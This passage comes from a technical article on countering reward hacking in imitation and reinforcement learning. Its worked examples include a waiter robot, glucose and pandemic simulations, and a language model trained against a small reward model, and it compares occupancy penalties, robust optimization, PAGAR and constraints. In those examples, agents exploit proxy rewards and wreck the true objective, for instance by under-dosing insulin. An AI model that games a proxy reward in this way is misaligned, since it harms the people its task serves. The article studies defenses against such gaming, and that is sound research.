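
with both gains measured in standard deviations of the respective reward. If r is 0.8, G is 1 and χ² is 1, the agent gains at least 0.5. If it needs a χ² of 4 to achieve the same G, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out a loss.

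#### Why action probabilities aren't enough

Companies that train language models on human preferences usually apply a different penalty, which compares the probabilities that the new and old policies give to each action. This penalty is easier to calculate, but small differences in action can add up.

Suppose the reference policy nudges the tray left or right by a tenth of a degree at each step, with equal probability, and the new policy nudges it left 55% of the time. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is 0.005 per step. After 1,000 steps, the new policy's tray tilts 10 degrees to the left on average, while the reference policy's is usually within about 3 degrees of level. The KL divergence between the two distributions of tilt is then about 5, a thousand times the per-step divergence. A penalty on occupancy measures captures this difference directly.

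Laidlaw and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation of blood glucose control. The proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, so the agent learned to give slightly less insulin at each step. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward in four environments, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength, and both penalties use χ². The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. In the last environment, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing where all the plants look watered.

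| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on occupancy measures | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its reference policy. In the glucose simulation, the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, and the action penalty achieved none. In the traffic simulation, the occupancy penalty achieved 84% and the action penalty 73%. This gap was larger than the standard deviation between runs for either penalty.

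The pandemic result matters most here because the proxy reward entirely omits one feature, the political damage caused by restrictions. The occupancy penalty prevented a collapse but achieved only 11% of the possible improvement. One would expect this from a method that keeps an agent near its old behaviour without giving it any information about the missing feature.

#### What the reference policy has to provide

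ORPO's guarantee holds only if the agent sticks to things the reference policy sometimes does, and if the proxy correlates with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. If the cloned robot never tilts its tray, its walking reward may correlate perfectly with the true reward. Then r is 1 and the formula for λ gives no penalty, so the builders would have to set λ by hand.

A poor reference policy also limits the result. If the cloned robot spills on 20% of trips, the penalty gives no incentive to reduce that to 2%. The theorem assumes a fixed proxy reward, and all of the tests used one, so using the penalty with a co-trained discriminator is still an extrapolation. The penalty seems well suited to drift, because the robot can return to its old tray position without losing any walking reward.

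### How accurate the second discriminator must be

In ordinary adversarial imitation, a discriminator that is too accurate can leave the agent with little to learn from, but in ORPO the discriminator can be too inaccurate. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO agents still visited states that the reference policy never reached. The original ORPO code gave the discriminator only a few updates per round, so the discriminator underestimated how unusual those states were. When Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator more thoroughly, agents visited such states much less often.

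Accuracy improves slowly with more data. In Liu and colleagues' error bound, the sampling term shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. They also suspect that the discriminator missed some rare events in the pandemic and glucose simulations, because it identified no unvisited states for any agent.

Their own method trains the agent against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This gives a sharper guarantee,

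r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

In the example with r = 0.8 and G = χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Across the tested environments, agents trained this way did better than ORPO's under the worst such reward and still earned competitive true reward.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features from a known list. It did best when the list was complete, but its performance fell when Liu and colleagues tested it with features missing. The general version's performance fell very little in the same test. The general version is therefore the better choice for a designer who suspects that the list is incomplete, although the second version's results are easier to interpret.

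Both versions need a value for r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept those that gave the best worst-case return. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### Preferences and constraints

People can compare two clips of the robot and say which they prefer. A reward model trained on these judgements can cover qualities that nobody knows how to measure, such as whether guests feel crowded. But the reward model is another proxy, and an agent can exploit it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. Without a penalty, the true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With a χ² penalty, it rose to 16.9. (They treat a whole reply as one action, so penalties on actions and on occupancy measures are the same here.)

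Explicit constraints suit a designer who knows what level of an unmeasured behaviour is acceptable. The restaurant robot's builders might allow the tray to tilt more than five degrees in at most 1% of steps, and the training program would raise the penalty for tilting until the robot met this limit. With an ordinary penalty, they would have to guess how much walking reward a degree of tilt is worth. A constraint can therefore handle displacement as well as drift. The rigid-wristed robot would slow down as much as it needed to meet the limit, and the builders could see how much walking reward it lost.

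Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing a list of constraints. The objection is fair for requirements nobody has thought of. But the builders already know about spilling, and a limit on it may be much easier to choose than a reward weight. They would still need a tilt sensor, at least in the simulator.

### Doing well under many rewards

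The same demonstrations can fit several different rewards. In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) train an agent to do reasonably well under all plausible rewards instead of very well under one. Their method, PAGAR, considers every reward under which the expert scores within a chosen margin of the best possible policy.

PAGAR trains a main policy and a second policy. For any candidate reward, it trains the second policy to score as high as possible, and the main policy's *regret* is the second policy's score minus its own. PAGAR searches for the candidate reward with the highest regret, then trains the main policy to reduce that regret.

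Suppose recordings of the waiters fit both a reward for their gait and a reward for keeping the tray steady, each with a maximum score of 10.

| Policy | Gait reward | Tray reward | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks like a waiter and spills | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Shuffles with a level tray | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Walks slightly slowly with a fairly level tray | 8 | 8 | 2 |

A method that settled on the gait reward would choose the first policy, while PAGAR would choose the third. But PAGAR would do so only if the program can represent the tray reward. If the program's inputs describe only the gait, the second column of scores disappears, and the policy that spills has a regret of zero. Zhou and Li's guarantees likewise require the candidate rewards to include ones that fit the task. PAGAR can therefore help when an available input has too little influence on the reward, but it can't make up for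 a missing input.

Zhou and Li tested PAGAR with GAIL and VAIL in small grid worlds. The combinations learned faster than either method alone, and also did better when the demonstrations came from a simpler maze than the one the agent had to solve. They also added PAGAR to RECOIL, which learns from stored data. The average score on a simulated runner rose from 80.8 to 92.9, although RECOIL's runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6. Adding PAGAR made no difference on a simulated walker.

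The second policy roughly doubles the reinforcement learning work, though the two can train in parallel. The designer also has to choose the margin. If it is too small, the set may leave out the right reward, and if it is too large, no policy can do well under every candidate. None of the tests withheld a feature and measured it afterwards.

### Rewarding the match less strongly

Economists advise employers to tie less pay to a measured task when that task displaces valuable unmeasured work. The earlier example, in which a penalty of strength c pulls the measured effort a towards the expert's 0.67, can show whether this advice also applies to a reward for matching the expert. The table is for the rigid-wristed robot (k = 0.9), with some separate motivation to look after the tray (v = 1).

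| Strength c | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b | Value if b is worth the same as a | Value if b is worth three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 2.41 |

The advice still applies when walking displaces careful carrying and the drinks are valuable enough. It is less useful than in the original model because a matching reward already gives the robot no incentive to go beyond the waiters' level. When k = 0, as in drift, changing c has no effect on b.

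Changing c also doesn't help a robot whose only reward comes from the discriminator, because its v and b are both zero. Unless there is a bonus for varied actions, halving all its discriminator rewards wouldn't change which policy is best. Weakening the discriminator reward therefore helps only if another term, such as a task reward or a penalty for leaving the reference policy, can guide the behaviour instead.

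There is little direct evidence from real systems. WASABI reduced the imitation weight for the real robot but also strengthened the joint-acceleration penalty, so their effects can't be separated. In the music study, a moderate discriminator weight worked better than a doubled one, but the doubled weight worsened the fit with the melody, which was part of the task reward and therefore measured.

### The remedies compared

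| Cause | Remedy | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminator lacks an input | Add the feature that most lowers teaching risk | Beat random choice in Haug and colleagues' grid worlds | Needs the true reward weights and ignores coupling |
| Nobody has a formula for the missing feature | Learn it from feature traces | Bobu and colleagues taught a real arm six features | Somebody has to notice the omission, and the sensors must cover it |
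| The discriminator relies on irrelevant differences | Regularisation or TRAIL's constraint | Spectral normalisation did best of seven regularisers, and TRAIL raised one lifting score from 30 to 180 | Can suppress relevant differences too |
| The agent exploits a frozen discriminator | Co-training | The language-model student wrote overlong replies only with the frozen discriminator | Updates can lag behind the agent and add no inputs |
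| Unmeasured behaviour drifts | Occupancy penalty | Laidlaw and colleagues got 86% of the possible improvement for glucose and 11% for the pandemic, using fixed proxies | Needs a good reference policy and an accurate second discriminator |
| The demonstrations fit several rewards | Train against many candidate rewards | Zhou and Li improved on GAIL and VAIL in grid worlds | Can't represent a reward for a missing input |
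| Better matching displaces other behaviour | A constraint, or a weaker matching reward alongside another term | Mainly theory | A constraint needs a measurement, and a weaker reward does nothing on its own |
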